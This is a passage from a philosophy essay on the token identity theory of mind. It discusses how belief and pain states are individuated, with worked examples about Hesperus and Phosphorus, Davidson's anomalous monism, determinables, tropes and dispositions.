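Ana calls a bright object she sees in the evening "Hesperus" and a bright object she sees in the morning "Phosphorus". Both are Venus, but she doesn't know that. At noon she believes that Hesperus is bright and she believes that Phosphorus is bright. For a Russellian, the content in both cases is ⟨⟨Venus⟩, being bright⟩. The long propositions are therefore the same too, so by the rule Ana is in one state.

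This is hard to accept, because the beliefs seem to have different effects. Ana puts her camera by the door for after dinner because she believes that Hesperus is bright, and she sets an alarm for five in the morning because she believes that Phosphorus is bright. At one o'clock she reads, wrongly, that Phosphorus has faded, so she cancels the alarm but leaves the camera where it is. Pollock (2004), in *The Structure of Thought*, holds that a thinker who could give up one belief without the other has two beliefs. If one of Ana's beliefs ended at one o'clock and the other didn't, the indiscernibility of identicals implies that they were never the same state.

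The original reason for preferring Russell's propositions to Frege's was that a neurologist's way of thinking about Ana's pain shouldn't affect which state it is. But Ana's way of thinking about Venus is part of what is going on in her, rather than an outsider's description of her state, and it affects when she gets up.

A Fregean can deal with this by replacing the content. Ana can rationally accept "Hesperus is bright" while rejecting "Phosphorus is bright", just as the student did with the sentences about Twain and Clemens. So these sentences express two Fregean propositions, H and Ph, and she is in two states:

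⟨⟨Ana, H, noon⟩, believing⟩

⟨⟨Ana, Ph, noon⟩, believing⟩

The long propositions are still Russellian, because they contain Ana herself and the relation of believing, and a Russellian proposition can have a Fregean one as a constituent. Pollock (2005), in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, combines the two views in much this way. He represents a state of affairs as a pair ⟨x, P⟩ that contains the actual object x. But he takes propositions to be what we believe, and denies that they can have objects as constituents, because we always have to think of an object in some particular way.

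Many philosophers doubt that senses can play this role. Suppose a man has Charles on his left and Paul on his right. He points at Paul and says "He lives in New Jersey", which is true, while Charles lives in Illinois. If Charles and Paul had swapped places, what the man said would still have been true, because Paul would still live in New Jersey. But it would have been false that the person on the man's right lives in New Jersey. So what he said seems to be about Paul himself, not about whoever fits a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses some replies, such as using the description "the person *actually* on my right", but presents none as satisfactory. The example is also about what people say rather than what they believe. Pollock allows that a speaker may assert a proposition with Paul himself in it, but thinks the speaker and hearers believe something else.

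Russellians can instead keep Venus in the content and add the way in which Ana believes it. Believing then becomes a relation between a person, a proposition, a way of thinking of the proposition and a time:

⟨⟨Ana, ⟨⟨Venus⟩, being bright⟩, w₁, noon⟩, believing⟩

⟨⟨Ana, ⟨⟨Venus⟩, being bright⟩, w₂, noon⟩, believing⟩

Russellians who say something like this disagree about whether the report "Ana believes that Phosphorus is bright" is still true after one o'clock. Mark Crimmins and John Perry, and separately Mark Richard, can say it is not, because on their accounts the truth of the report depends on more than which proposition she believes. Salmon says it is still true, and looks outside semantics for an explanation of why it sounds wrong. This dispute is about reports, so either side can accept that Ana was in two states at noon.

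Soames (2022), in *Cognitive Propositions*, treats propositions as types of mental act and builds ways of thinking into some of them. Predicating brightness of Venus is one type. Doing so while picking out Venus by the name "Hesperus" is a more specific type, and doing so by the name "Phosphorus" is another. In another of Soames's examples, which involves no names, a man who sees his own reflection in a window without recognizing it may believe "He is in danger" but not "I am in danger", although both represent the same man as being in danger. We can easily imagine that only the belief "I am in danger" would make him jump.

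On Soames's account, anyone who performs one of the specific acts also performs the general one. So if we give each proposition its own state, Ana is in three belief states at noon, two specific and one general. This is the same problem as with the stabbing and the killing. We could say that her general belief is nothing over and above the specific ones, but that doesn't follow from the Russellian rule.

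So there are several ways to get two states out of Ana's case, and all of them rely on something besides Ana, Venus, brightness, believing and noon. We then need to know when two senses, or two ways of thinking, are the same. Bacon (2022), in *A Theory of Structured Propositions*, warns us to be careful about where we locate such differences. Max is bad at arithmetic, and believes that 117 = 117 but not that 117 = 98 + 19. Since 98 + 19 and 117 are the same number, one can't have parts that the other lacks. The difference is in how Max represents the number, which we need to include in a theory of his belief states but should ignore in a theory of numbers.

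### Could the state be a true proposition?

So far, propositions have only been labels for states. Ana's pain can't simply be the proposition that she is in pain at noon, because that proposition exists even if she feels fine. The obvious way to still identify states with propositions is to say that states are *true* propositions, which would make them facts, on one common view of facts.

The repair doesn't work. Suppose that Ana is in pain at noon, but that an aspirin at eleven would have prevented it. If she had taken the aspirin, the proposition that she is in pain at noon would still have existed, but it would have been false. So if her pain is that proposition, her pain would still have existed too, but surely there would have been no pain. Adding the word "true" makes no difference, because a true proposition could have been false and still existed, just as a mayor could have lost the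 election and still existed.

Pollock accepts a consequence like this for states of affairs. In his view, Washington's being the second president of the United States exists but doesn't *obtain*, whereas there is no such event as the 47th game in the 1971 World Cup. Ana's being in pain at noon would then exist whatever she took at eleven, and the aspirin would only prevent it from obtaining. This is consistent, but we were looking for something that exists only if Ana is in pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *States of Affairs* treats it as an open dispute whether there are any states of affairs that are not the case.

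Facts do better if we stop identifying them with propositions. Jeffrey King, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, uses "fact" for an object's having a property. Dara's having the property of swimming is a fact only if Dara swims, and it makes the proposition that she swims true without being that proposition. (King thinks that the proposition is a fact too, but a different and much odder one. Roughly, it is the fact that some language has a sentence joining a word for Dara to a word for swimming, in a way that ascribes swimming to her. That could be so even if Dara had never swum.)

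Facts of the first kind meet Kim's existence condition. But Kim was already talking about an object's having a property, so the proposition is again only a label for this. It is also unclear whether we have found any *token states*, since someone like Marcus, who denies that there are any, can agree that it is a fact that Ana is in pain.

Another difficulty is that Ana's pain occurs where she is and wakes her up, while a list of a woman, a relation and a time does neither. Pollock would dispute the point about causation, because he thinks causation holds primarily between states of affairs, as when the car's hitting an icy patch caused it to go out of control. On his account, events cause things only in the way objects do. A tree can cause an accident by being too close to the road, and a soccer game can cause a riot by being badly officiated.

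Pollock may be right about how causal explanations work, but that doesn't support identifying a state with a list. On his view, if the car had missed the ice, the state of affairs of its hitting the ice would still have existed but would have caused nothing. A state of affairs must obtain to cause anything, and the list exists whether or not the car hits the ice. Pollock agrees that states of affairs have no location. He puts them in "logical space" and events in the physical world.

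### Which tuple?

The tuples above put the property or relation last, while Kim puts the property in the middle. Three items can go in six orders, and allowing lists inside lists adds more possibilities. These are all different tuples, so Ana's pain could be at most one of them. There seems to be no reason for it to be one rather than another, which suggests that it is none of them.

Paul Benacerraf argued in this way about numbers in 1965. Set theorists can define the number 2 as {{∅}} or as {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set. Both definitions work, but the sets are different, so 2 can't be both, and nothing favours either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for propositions, since ⟨R, ⟨o⟩⟩ seems to serve as well as ⟨⟨o⟩, R⟩. It adds that tuples in general aren't true or false; ⟨1, 2, 3⟩, for example, is neither.

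If a tuple is only a label, the choice of order is harmless. Map references can put east before north or north before east, as long as everybody knows the convention. But not every identification is arbitrary in this way. Dixon and Gilmore, in *Speaks's Reduction of Propositions to Properties*, discuss the view that the proposition that grass is green is the property of being such that grass is green. They object that the proposition could just as well be a two-place relation, or a 17-place one. But they also say that someone who already believes in states of affairs, including ones that don't obtain, could identify the proposition with grass's being green without being arbitrary. So perhaps some propositions are states of affairs. Even then, they wouldn't be pains, for the reason given in the aspirin example.

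When a proposition involves a relation, the order of its constituents can't be purely conventional. We can choose to write the person who is afraid first, but this presupposes that the relation itself distinguishes the one who fears from the one who is feared. Bacon says the defining assumption of the structured view is that constituents have an order that doesn't depend on any language. Ostertag (2019), in *Structured propositions and the logical form of predication*, argues that no sequence can play the role of a proposition without a controversial assumption about relations of this kind. He says the most promising theory that avoids the assumption can't distinguish Brutus's stabbing Caesar from Caesar's stabbing Brutus.

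*Propositional or Non-Propositional Attitudes?* (Crawford 2014) describes a similar problem that Michael Jubien raised about belief. Believing that all dogs bark involves the same constituents as believing that all barkers are dogs. Jubien suggested that there are no propositions and that the believer puts the constituents together in the right way. That might work for the contents of beliefs, but it can't work for Ana's fearing Ben, because which of them is afraid doesn't depend on how anyone arranges them in thought.

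### The Russell-Myhill argument

The rule for individuating states also assumed that propositions have a structure much like that of sentences, so that a difference in any constituent makes a different proposition. This can't be true of all propositions if some other plausible assumptions hold. Russell gave the argument in an appendix to his book of 1903, and John Myhill gave it again in 1958. According to a history cited in *Predicativity, the Russell-Myhill Paradox, and Church's Intensional Logic* (2015), Russell never mentioned it again. In plain words it goes like this:

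1. For any collection C of propositions, there is a proposition that every proposition in C is true. Call it p(C).
2. If propositions are as finely structured as sentences, different collections give different propositions, because C is a constituent of p(C).
3. Sometimes p(C) belongs to C. If C contains every proposition, for example, it contains p(C). Sometimes p(C) doesn't belong to C, as when C is empty.
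4. Let D be the collection of every p(C) that does *not* belong to its own C.
5. Suppose p(D) belongs to D. Then p(D) is p(C) for some C that it doesn't belong to. By step 2, that C must be D. So p(D) doesn't belong to D.
6. Suppose instead that p(D) doesn't belong to D. Then it is just the sort of proposition that D collects, so it does belong to D.

Both suppositions lead to a contradiction because there aren't enough propositions to give each collection its own. Three propositions form eight collections, counting the empty one, and however many propositions there are, there are always more collections of them.

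Some philosophers have concluded that there are no structured propositions. Bacon thinks there may be, but that philosophers have modelled them too closely on sentences. He rejects the principle that if a's having F is the same proposition as b's having G, then F is G and a is b. In his example, applying the property of loving Alice to Alice gives the proposition that Alice loves Alice, and so does applying the property of being loved by Alice to Alice. But these are different properties, because Alice may love people who don't love her back. Bacon also rejects some standard assumptions about which complex properties there are.

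In *Russell-Myhill and Grounding*, Kment tries to save structured propositions in another way. Grounding is the relation that holds when one thing is the case in virtue of another. Kment argues that natural assumptions about grounding give us independent reasons to reject some of the principles about what exists that the paradox relies on. He leaves it to future work to extend this argument to every version of the paradox.

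The argument needs propositions about collections of propositions, and Ana's pain doesn't involve any. We could probably keep the fine structure for simple propositions about people, properties and times. Beliefs are more vulnerable to the argument, because a belief can have any proposition as its content, including the proposition that every proposition in some collection is true.

Bacon's example might also seem to allow token identity without type identity. On Kim's identity condition, if Ana's having M at noon is the same state as her having P at noon, then M is P. Bacon rejects the corresponding general principle about propositions, even when the subject is the same on both sides. On his account, if Ana pities herself at noon, her having the property of pitying Ana is the same proposition as her having the property of being pitied by Ana. If we individuated states by such propositions,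 one state would have two constitutive properties.

But this depends on Ana's occurring twice in the proposition, so that removing her from one place leaves a different property than removing her from the other. Neither being in pain nor having an active cortex has Ana as a constituent, so she occurs only once in the proposition that she is in pain, and removing her leaves only one property. If that proposition were also the proposition that she has an active cortex, being in pain would still have to be the same property as having an active cortex.

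## The view that one token can be mental and physical while the types differ

On Kim's view, token identity implies property identity, so Ana's pain can't be a physical state unless being in pain is a physical property. Many philosophers have wanted to say that the pain is physical even though being in pain is not a physical property. Donald Davidson did so by denying that events have constitutive properties. On his account, an event is a particular with no internal structure, and any number of descriptions can be true of it. Cynthia and Graham Macdonald agree with Kim that an event is an instance of a property, but they think one instance can be an instance of two properties.

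### Buttering the toast

If Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight, then he buttered the toast. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection that includes his 1960s papers on events, asks why this follows. The inference is hard to explain if the long sentence states a relation among five things (Jones, the toast, the bathroom, the knife and midnight) and the short one states a relation between two, because those would be different relations, and we can't generally infer one relation from another. We could treat the short sentence as an abbreviation of "Jones buttered the toast somewhere with something at some time", but Anthony Kenny, who had raised the problem, objected that we could never be sure how many places to leave for such details.

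Davidson's solution is to read the sentence as a claim that there was an event of a certain sort:

There is an event e such that e was a buttering of the toast by Jones, e was in the bathroom, e was with a knife, and e was at midnight.

Each adverbial phrase adds a clause about e. If we drop some of the clauses, the shorter sentence still follows, just as "Ana owns a house" follows from "Ana owns a house with four bedrooms". "Doris capsized the canoe yesterday" doesn't refer to any particular event. It is true whether she capsized it once or several times, just as "There is a mosquito in here" is true whether there is one mosquito or several. But if Jones buttered the toast only once, then his buttering of the toast and his buttering of it with a knife are the same event, because only one event fits either description.

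Some adverbs don't fit this pattern. Davidson denied that "intentionally" and "allegedly" stand for properties of events. He also admitted that he had no satisfactory treatment of "slowly", because the same event can be a fast swim across the Channel but a slow crossing of it. He took comfort that adjectives like "tall" raise the same problem for every account of objects such as people and giraffes.

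Philosophers who reject events can reverse the analysis and paraphrase talk of events with adverbs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Geach held that to call Anita's walk pleasant is just to say that Anita walked pleasantly. It also isn't obvious that the argument extends from events to states. Terence Parsons thought it did, because "Brutus is in the park under the tree" entails "Brutus is in the park" in much the same way. But in *Mental Events*, Davidson says that his own theory of mind doesn't address states, if they differ from events. So the theory clearly covers the onset of Ana's pain, which is a change in her, but may not cover the steady pain that follows.

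The argument from adverbs gives Davidson a kind of event that can be both a pain and a firing of neurons, much as one man can be both the professor and the dean. It doesn't show whether a pain is a brain event, and Davidson accepted that logic alone doesn't settle the more interesting questions of identity.

### Three principles

Davidson's argument for token identity uses three principles, which look as though they can't all be true:

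- **Causal interaction.** At least some mental events cause physical events or have physical causes. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, then various perceptions, calculations and decisions played a causal role in its sinking.
- **The nomological character of causality.** Where one event causes another, some strict law covers them.
- **The anomalism of the mental.** There are no strict laws by which we could predict and explain mental events.

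If a decision causes an arm to move, the second principle requires a law, and the third seems to rule it out. Davidson replies that causation relates events however we describe them, while laws apply to events only under particular descriptions. The law that covers the decision and the movement need not mention decisions. He then turns the reply into a proof:

1. Let m be a mental event, such as Ana's deciding to take an aspirin, and suppose that m causes a physical event p, the movement of her arm.
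2. By the second principle, m and p have descriptions under which they fall under a strict law.
3. By the third principle, that law doesn't use mental vocabulary. It must be a physical law.
4. So m has a physical description.
5. An event with a physical description is a physical event. So m is physical.

A similar argument works when the physical event is the cause. No step mentions a property that m consists in, so Kim's identity condition does not apply. The proof also leaves open which physical event the decision is. Davidson thought that somebody could know the world's entire physical history without being able to predict or explain a single mental event, described as mental. His view, anomalous monism, is that there is one kind of event but no strict laws connect the mental with the physical.

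The third principle needs the most defence. If a man says "Yes" when we ask him whether there is life on Mars, this shows that he believes it only if he understands English, made the sound on purpose and took our sounds to be a question. These are all further mental conditions, so we haven't defined the belief in terms of behaviour alone, and Davidson thinks that every repair to the definition would leave us needing another. We attribute beliefs and desires as a package, looking for one that makes the person largely consistent and reasonable, and we have to be ready to revise it as evidence comes in. Physical theory has no counterpart to this demand for rationality. Davidson says that this argument is not a proof, but he expects generalizations about minds and brains to remain useful rules of thumb that we can't sharpen into strict laws.

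Davidson's argument against type identity has little to do with whether pain is physically different in octopuses and humans. He allows that some very long physical predicate might happen to be true of exactly the events that a mental predicate is true of, but he denies that this match could be a law. His position would therefore survive the discovery that all creatures in pain have very similar brains. That discovery would be a problem for someone who rejected type identity because of multiple realizability.

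Davidson's reasons for denying that there are strict laws about mental events suit beliefs much better than pains. We have to make sense of Ana as a rational person to work out what she believes, but it is hard to see why we would have to do so to work out whether her tooth hurts. Davidson defines mental events using verbs like "believe", "intend" and "notice", and concedes that it may seem doubtful whether feeling a pain qualifies. He includes it by using a very generous test, on which an event is mental if any description that picks it out uses such a verb essentially. By that test, a collision of two distant stars is a mental event, because we can pick it out as the collision that happened just as Jones noticed a pencil rolling across his desk. Davidson accepts this result because counting too many events as mental only makes it harder for all mental events to be physical. But pains can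 then count as mental without his having given any reason to think that there are no strict laws about them.

The test for being physical may also be too generous, which would matter more. Katz (1975), in *Davidson on the Identity Theory*, sees no reason why we couldn't describe every mental event solely by its relations to physical events. Even a dualist's non-physical pain might be described as "the event that made this hand move at 12.01". If such a description were enough to make an event physical, the dualist would count as a physicalist. Davidson's proof is less open to this objection than his definition, because it requires the mental event m to have a physical description that fits a strict law.

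### Same causes and effects, or same place and time

Anyone who claims that two descriptions fit one event owes some account of when events are identical. In 1969 Davidson proposed that they are identical if and only if they have exactly the same causes and effects:

x = y if and only if, for every event z, (z caused x ↔ z caused y) and (x caused z ↔ y caused z).

He thought this would be especially useful for the mind. Our best evidence that someone's pain is a certain physiological event is likely to be evidence that they have the same causes and effects.

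Davidson noted that the condition might seem circular, but pointed out that no identity sign appears on its right-hand side. Critics, among them W. V. Quine, replied that the causes and effects are themselves events. Suppose that Ana's pain causes a wince and that the activity in her cortex causes muscles in her face to contract. The pain and the activity are one event only if they have the same effects, so we need to know whether the wince is the contraction. But the wince and the contraction are one event only if they have the same causes, so we need to know whether the pain is the activity. Answering "yes" to both questions satisfies the condition, and so does answering "no" to both. (The condition also implies that there is at most one event with no causes and no effects.) It may still be true that identical events always share their causes and effects, but we can't use this to work out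 which events are identical unless we already know that about some others.

In 1985 Davidson agreed that his criterion was unsatisfactory and adopted Quine's, on which events are identical if and only if they occupy the same places at the same times. He had considered that criterion in 1969 but hesitated because of the example of a metal ball that warms up as it rotates. If the warming and the rotation take up the same minute, they are one event by Quine's criterion, but Davidson had found it natural to call them two.

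Davidson already saw a counterargument in 1969. The warming and the rotation might both just be the sum of the motions of the ball's particles during that minute. In 1985 he said that his worry about the ball was "perhaps overdone", and that Quine's criterion was better because it gave the same result without relying on a scientific theory.

The argument about particles isn't convincing. The rotation is a motion that all the particles share, while the ball gets warmer because their disorderly motion increases. The full history of the particles includes both, but that doesn't make either one the full history. The rotation and the warming can also have different causes, as when a motor turns the ball and a flame heats it. If they are one event, starting the motor caused the ball's warming. Davidson can reply that this is true but explains nothing, because starting the motor caused an event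 that was a warming, and only explanation depends on how we describe that event. This reply worked well for Brutus, who had nothing left to do once he had stabbed Caesar, but it is weaker here because someone could have put out the flame without slowing the ball.

Bennett finds it plausible that when a cannonball spins as it flies over a city wall, its journey and its rotation are different events. Quine, by contrast, was willing to say that if a man whistles a song for exactly as long as he walks to the bus stop, the whistling is the walk. Baratella (2019), in *Objects, Events, and Property-Instances*, quotes him identifying both with the same temporal segment of the man. Davidson did not go as far as Quine. He held that an event and an object can fill the same stretch of space and time and still differ, since an object lasts through changes and an event is a change.

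A case like that of the metal ball could easily arise in Ana's brain. Suppose her pain occupies a patch of cortex for ten minutes, and the patch also warms slightly during that time. By Quine's criterion, the pain is the warming, and it is also whatever else goes on throughout exactly that patch for exactly those ten minutes. A dualist who thinks that pains happen in the brain but are something over and above the firing of neurons is then wrong by definition.

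It is also unclear how we would find out that the pain occupies that patch. Davidson says that we usually locate mental events only by saying whose they are, with a few dubious exceptions such as pains and itches. His general rule is that an event is located in the smallest part of the object such that a change in that part is identical with the event. To apply this rule to Ana's decision to take an aspirin, we would already need to know which change in her brain is the decision, which is what we wanted to learn from the criterion.

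None of this refutes the proof in "Mental Events", which doesn't rely on any criterion. But without a good criterion, it is hard to say what its conclusion means beyond the claim that one thing satisfies two descriptions.

### Red and scarlet

According to Schneider, philosophers lost interest in events as Davidson understood them after criticisms like these, and began to treat token identity as a relation between instances of properties. Critics also worried about causation. If the strict law that covers Ana's decision mentions only its physical features, the fact that it was a decision seems to make no difference to whether her arm moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics who concluded that anomalous monism leaves mental events with no causal or explanatory powers.

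The Macdonalds want to avoid this result. In *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, they ask how someone raised an arm, and think the simple answer, that it was a consequence of intending to, is on the right track. Moore and Campbell, who criticize their view, explain how it is supposed to help. If a distinct physical event were already sufficient for the arm's going up, the mental event would have nothing left to contribute causally. But if the mental event *is* the physical event, the two don't compete. Graham Macdonald calls this essentially Davidson's solution, though the Macdonalds, unlike Davidson, take events to be exemplifications of properties.

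The relation of red to scarlet is a useful model. Being red isn't the same property as being scarlet, because crimson things are red too. But a scarlet traffic light is red *by* being scarlet, not by having a second colour as well, and it is natural to say that this instance of scarlet is also an instance of red. Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates. If pain is related to certain kinds of brain activity in a similar way, then the activity in Ana's cortex is an instance of pain, and so is some quite different activity in an octopus, just as instances of scarlet and crimson are both instances of red.

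Kim's identity condition doesn't rule this out, because the Macdonalds treat only one of the two properties as constitutive of the event. On their view, Ana's pain has a physical constitutive property and is also an instance of a mental property. So they would reject the first step of the derivation in Kim's theory, where we wrote the pain as [x, M, t], with the mental property M as constitutive.

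Pain may not be related to Ana's cortical state as red is to scarlet. Anyone who knows what scarlet is knows that scarlet things are red, but a neurologist could know a great deal about Ana's cortex and still wonder whether she was in pain. The Macdonalds could reply that this gap is between two ways of thinking, not between two instances. A bigger difference is that scarlet and crimson are plainly similar as colours, while the states of Ana's cortex and the octopus's brain may share no physical similarity that would explain why both are cases of pain.

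Crane, in *Causation and determinable properties*, notes that we sometimes give a determinable as the cause, as when a driver stops because the light is red. On the shared-instance view, the instance of red that stopped the driver was the instance of scarlet, so there was only one cause. But we can still ask whether it stopped her because it was red or because it was scarlet, and the answer is surely "red", since she would also have stopped for crimson. This is encouraging for anyone who wants pain to be causally relevant, but it also shows that sharing an instance isn't enough to settle which property is relevant. Moore and Campbell think the Macdonalds settle this only by relying on a dubious version of the principle that sufficient physical causes exclude mental ones.

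### Schneider's dilemma about properties

Schneider argues that anyone who rejects type identity and wants to avoid reduction cannot accept token identity between instances of properties. Her target is non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical properties without being reducible to them. She asks whether one token could be an instance of both a mental property M and a distinct physical property P. Her argument depends on what properties are.

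Suppose first that properties are universals, which many things can share, and that each has its own inner nature, independent of what it causes. On this "categoricalist" view, two properties could swap all their causal powers and each would remain the property it was. Every token of a property has the inner nature distinctive of that property. Since M and P are different properties, their natures differ, so by the indiscernibility of identicals no token of M is a token of P.

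Schneider considers three ways to avoid this problem. First, the tokens of M might have the natures of various physical properties and lack M's own nature, but then it is hard to see why they would be tokens of M. Second, M's nature might be disjunctive, so that to be in pain is to have one physical nature or another. But this identifies M with a disjunction of physical properties, which is a version of type identity. Third, the token might have both natures at once. Schneider answers that it would then belong to a third type with a combined nature, not to M. She adds that a "two-sided" view, on which properties essentially have both an inner nature and causal powers, has the same problem because the inner natures would still differ.

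Others think that a property's nature consists entirely of its causal powers. On the version that Schneider calls total dispositionalism, all of these powers are essential to the property, and each of its tokens has exactly the powers of the type. If M and P are distinct, one must have some power that the other lacks. A token can't both have that power and lack it, so again no token belongs to both types.

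On the selective version, only some of a property's powers are essential to it. A token could then have every power essential to being in pain as well as the further powers essential to P. Schneider credits this reply to Michael Huemer and agrees that her earlier argument doesn't apply to it. But she objects that the line between a property's essential and inessential powers is difficult to draw. She also finds it bizarre that the same power would be essential to the token's nature as a token of P but inessential to its nature as a token of M.

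The second objection is weak. If P requires a certain power and M doesn't, then a token needs the power to be a token of P but not to be a token of M, just as a colour instance has to be a particular shade to count as scarlet but not to count as red. A contradiction would follow only if M required its tokens to have the power inessentially, and the selective view doesn't imply that.

A defender can also resist the other arguments, because they assume that a token has *only* the powers and inner nature that come with a single type. Suppose a scarlet traffic light sets off a camera that reacts to scarlet but not to crimson. Being red doesn't by itself give a thing the power to set off the camera, since crimson things are red and don't set it off. So if the light's token of red has only the powers that come with being red, it can't set off the camera. The light's token of scarlet can, so there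 must be two tokens. Anyone who thinks the light has just one instance of colour should therefore deny that a token has only the powers that come with a single type. Likewise, a token with M's inner nature and something more might still be a token of M.

Schneider could reply that there is no universal *red*, only a word that covers many shades. Then the traffic light would not be an example of one token with two universals, and the Macdonalds would need another model. But she would need to argue for this, and many people who believe in universals would count red as one.

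*Identity Theory* suggests another way to resist. We use the word "property" both for what all round things have in common and for what gives an apple the power to leave a round dent in clay. It isn't obvious that these are the same entity. Multiple realizability shows that mental and physical *types* don't match one to one, but this might have no bearing on what produces effects in Ana. Schneider's arguments about universals assume that a token gets its nature from its type, which links what things have in common to what gives them their powers.

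The remaining possibility is that Ana's pain is a trope, a particular that nobody else could share. The type would then be just a set of tropes that resemble one another. Schneider accepts that a mental trope could be a physical trope on this view. The tropes in Ana and the octopus might differ physically but belong to the same set of pains because they play the same causal role. Pain would also have effects, because it would cause whatever the physical trope causes.

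But Schneider thinks that this is already reductive physicalism. On a trope theory, only tropes exist, and types are ways of sorting them. If every mental trope is physical, the difference between mental and physical types is just a difference in how we sort the same physical tropes. To avoid reduction, we would have to deny that mental tropes are physical, which would mean giving up token identity.

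Schneider grants that this wouldn't be an explanatory reduction, because we wouldn't have to translate talk about beliefs into talk about quarks. Many non-reductive physicalists may think this gives them most of what they wanted, in which case the disagreement is partly about the word "reductive". But her point is substantial, because a trope theorist who accepts token identity can't say that mental types are irreducible if that means the world contains something besides physical properties.

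It also isn't clear that one trope can be both a pain and a firing of neurons. Baratella takes it as obvious that an object's trope of being at 40°C isn't its trope of having a mass of 150 grams, even though the object has both at once. If tropes are simple, as he describes them, a theorist has to explain why pain and neural activity are more like red and scarlet than like temperature and mass.

### A vial with two poisons

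Paterson (2021) argues in *Dispositions and Token Identity* that multiple realizability is as much a problem for token identity as for type identity. He discusses dispositions, such as being fragile or poisonous, and the "categorical" properties that underlie them, such as molecular structure. He thinks the argument may also apply to beliefs and desires, if those are dispositions, but not to Davidson's events.

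Paterson's criterion for instances is that they are the same if and only if they belong to the same object at the same time and have the same causal role. Now take a vial that contains two deadly chemicals, DEATH1 and DEATH2, each of which is enough to kill anybody who drinks it. The vial is poisonous, and its poisonousness has two complete bases at once. Paterson calls this plural realization, and argues as follows:

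1. The vial's poisonousness and its containing DEATH1 have the same causal role at the same time, so they are the same instance.
2. The vial's poisonousness and its containing DEATH2 have the same causal role at the same time, so they are the same instance.
3. So its containing DEATH1 and its containing DEATH2 are the same instance.
4. But they aren't, because the chemicals are different.

This argument has the same form as the argument that being in pain can't be identical both to a property of Ana's brain and to a different property of an octopus's brain. But here we have only one object at one time, so we can't reply that different tokens have different bases.

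The obvious reply is that the vial's poisonousness is its containing both chemicals. Paterson answers with a case in which Jones, who is immune to DEATH1, and Smith, who is immune to DEATH2, both drink from the vial and die. If the poisonousness were the combination, both chemicals would have contributed to both deaths. But each man died from only the chemical he was not immune to.

We might say instead that the poisonousness is the vial's containing one chemical *or* the other. But then we could have said that pain is one brain property or another, and kept type identity. Someone might also reply that the vial has two instances of poisonousness, one for each chemical, but Paterson objects that two instances of a single type can't be identical to instances of two different types. He also doesn't think the vial must have two different dispositions. Two strains of *E. coli* can produce the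 same toxin while resisting antibiotics in different ways, and if we individuate dispositions by what they bring about, a vial that contains both strains has only one deadly disposition. Someone could distinguish dispositions more finely, but they could have drawn the same distinctions among types. Paterson concludes that the replies either fail or would have worked just as well for type identity, so moving from types to tokens gains nothing.

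But the case of the two drinkers also undermines Paterson's own argument. The vial's poisonousness can kill Jones, and its containing DEATH1 can't. By his criterion, the two therefore have different causal roles, so steps 1 and 2 are both false. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help the token identity theorist much, because the theorist now has to find some other physical instance to identify with the poisonousness.

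The best candidate may still be the vial's whole chemical composition. To defend it, we would have to reject Paterson's principle that a combination of properties contributes to an effect only if each of them contributes a part. He supports the principle with the example of a door that opens for anything red. When a round red object opens it, we shouldn't credit the combination of roundness and redness. That seems right about the door, but a football team can win a match in which one of its players never touches the ball. It isn't clear whether the vial is more like the round red object or the team.

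For pain, we would need a case where someone's brain does two different things at once, each sufficient by itself for the same pain. As far as the argument goes, no fact about brains rules this out, but such a case is much easier to construct with poisons.

### Soldiers and civilians

According to McGinn in *Mental and Physical Events*, even if token identity is true and every pain is some physical event, this would explain very little about why brains give rise to minds. Similarly, if every soldier in an army used to have a civilian job, then every colonel is identical to somebody who was a teacher, a tailor or a lawyer. But having been a tailor doesn't make anyone a colonel, and some former tailors are corporals.

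Token identity by itself allows the familiar possibility that one mental type goes with many physical types. McGinn points out that it equally allows one physical type to go with many mental types. Every pain, tickle and sensation of red could be a firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally associate with pain. Two people could even share all their physical properties and have completely different mental lives, although every mental event in each of them was a physical event. McGinn doubts that a theory compatible with this deserves the name "materialism", and compares it to the observation that every mental event occurs some number of miles from the equator.

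Davidson had a reply, because he thought that the mental *supervenes* on the physical: no two events can be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect. That rules out physical twins with different minds. But supervenience doesn't follow from token identity, and McGinn objects that Davidson doesn't explain why it holds. If mental types were physical types, it would be obvious why we can't change one without the other, but if the types differ, we have asserted this without explaining it.

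This criticism seems fair against anyone who treats token identity as a full account of mind and brain. It is less damaging to Davidson, who aimed to show how mental events can have physical effects without psychophysical laws. The Macdonalds' model looks better in this respect, because it is clear why scarlet things are red. But the explanation comes from what it is to be red, and we would need a similar account of what it is to be in pain to explain why both Ana's brain activity and the octopus's count as pain.

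McGinn, in *Mental Ontology*, sides with Kim about events, so he thinks that distinct types imply distinct tokens. Instead of identifying mental events with physical ones, he claims that every mental event happens in virtue of some physical event. He contrasts pain with cruelty. Neither being cruel nor feeling pain is a physical property, but we can see how a cruel act depends on movements of the body, because an act is something that a person does with their body. Feeling pain isn't a bodily action. McGinn believes that each pain depends on an event in the brain, but he finds this dependence baffling.

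## The view that there are no token states

Kim and the Macdonalds disagree about what a token state is, but they agree that when Ana is in a state, there is something to identify besides Ana and the type. Marcus thinks this is a mistake, at least for beliefs and desires. On his view, there are only people and the states that many people can be in, so nobody can show that Ana's token belief is a token state of her brain, because neither exists.

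Marcus starts by distinguishing two sorts of universal. A red chair is one of the chairs in a room, which we can count, but it isn't "a red", and there are no reds to count, only red things. Marcus says that the chair *instantiates* the universal chair but only *exemplifies* the universal red. He thinks states are like red. If Ana and Ben both believe that it is raining, there are two people and one state, and we shouldn't count her believing and his believing as two further items.

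Marcus contrasts states with events. If he crosses Columbus Avenue twice, there are two crossings, and neither of them is Marcus, since a crossing takes about fifteen seconds and he exists for much longer. A token state would likewise have to be a particular distinct from the person in that state. Marcus insists on this because Davidson needed tokens to belong both to a mental type and to a quite different physical type, and Marcus thinks that only particulars are "thick" enough to do so.

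### Streets, kidneys and cupcakes

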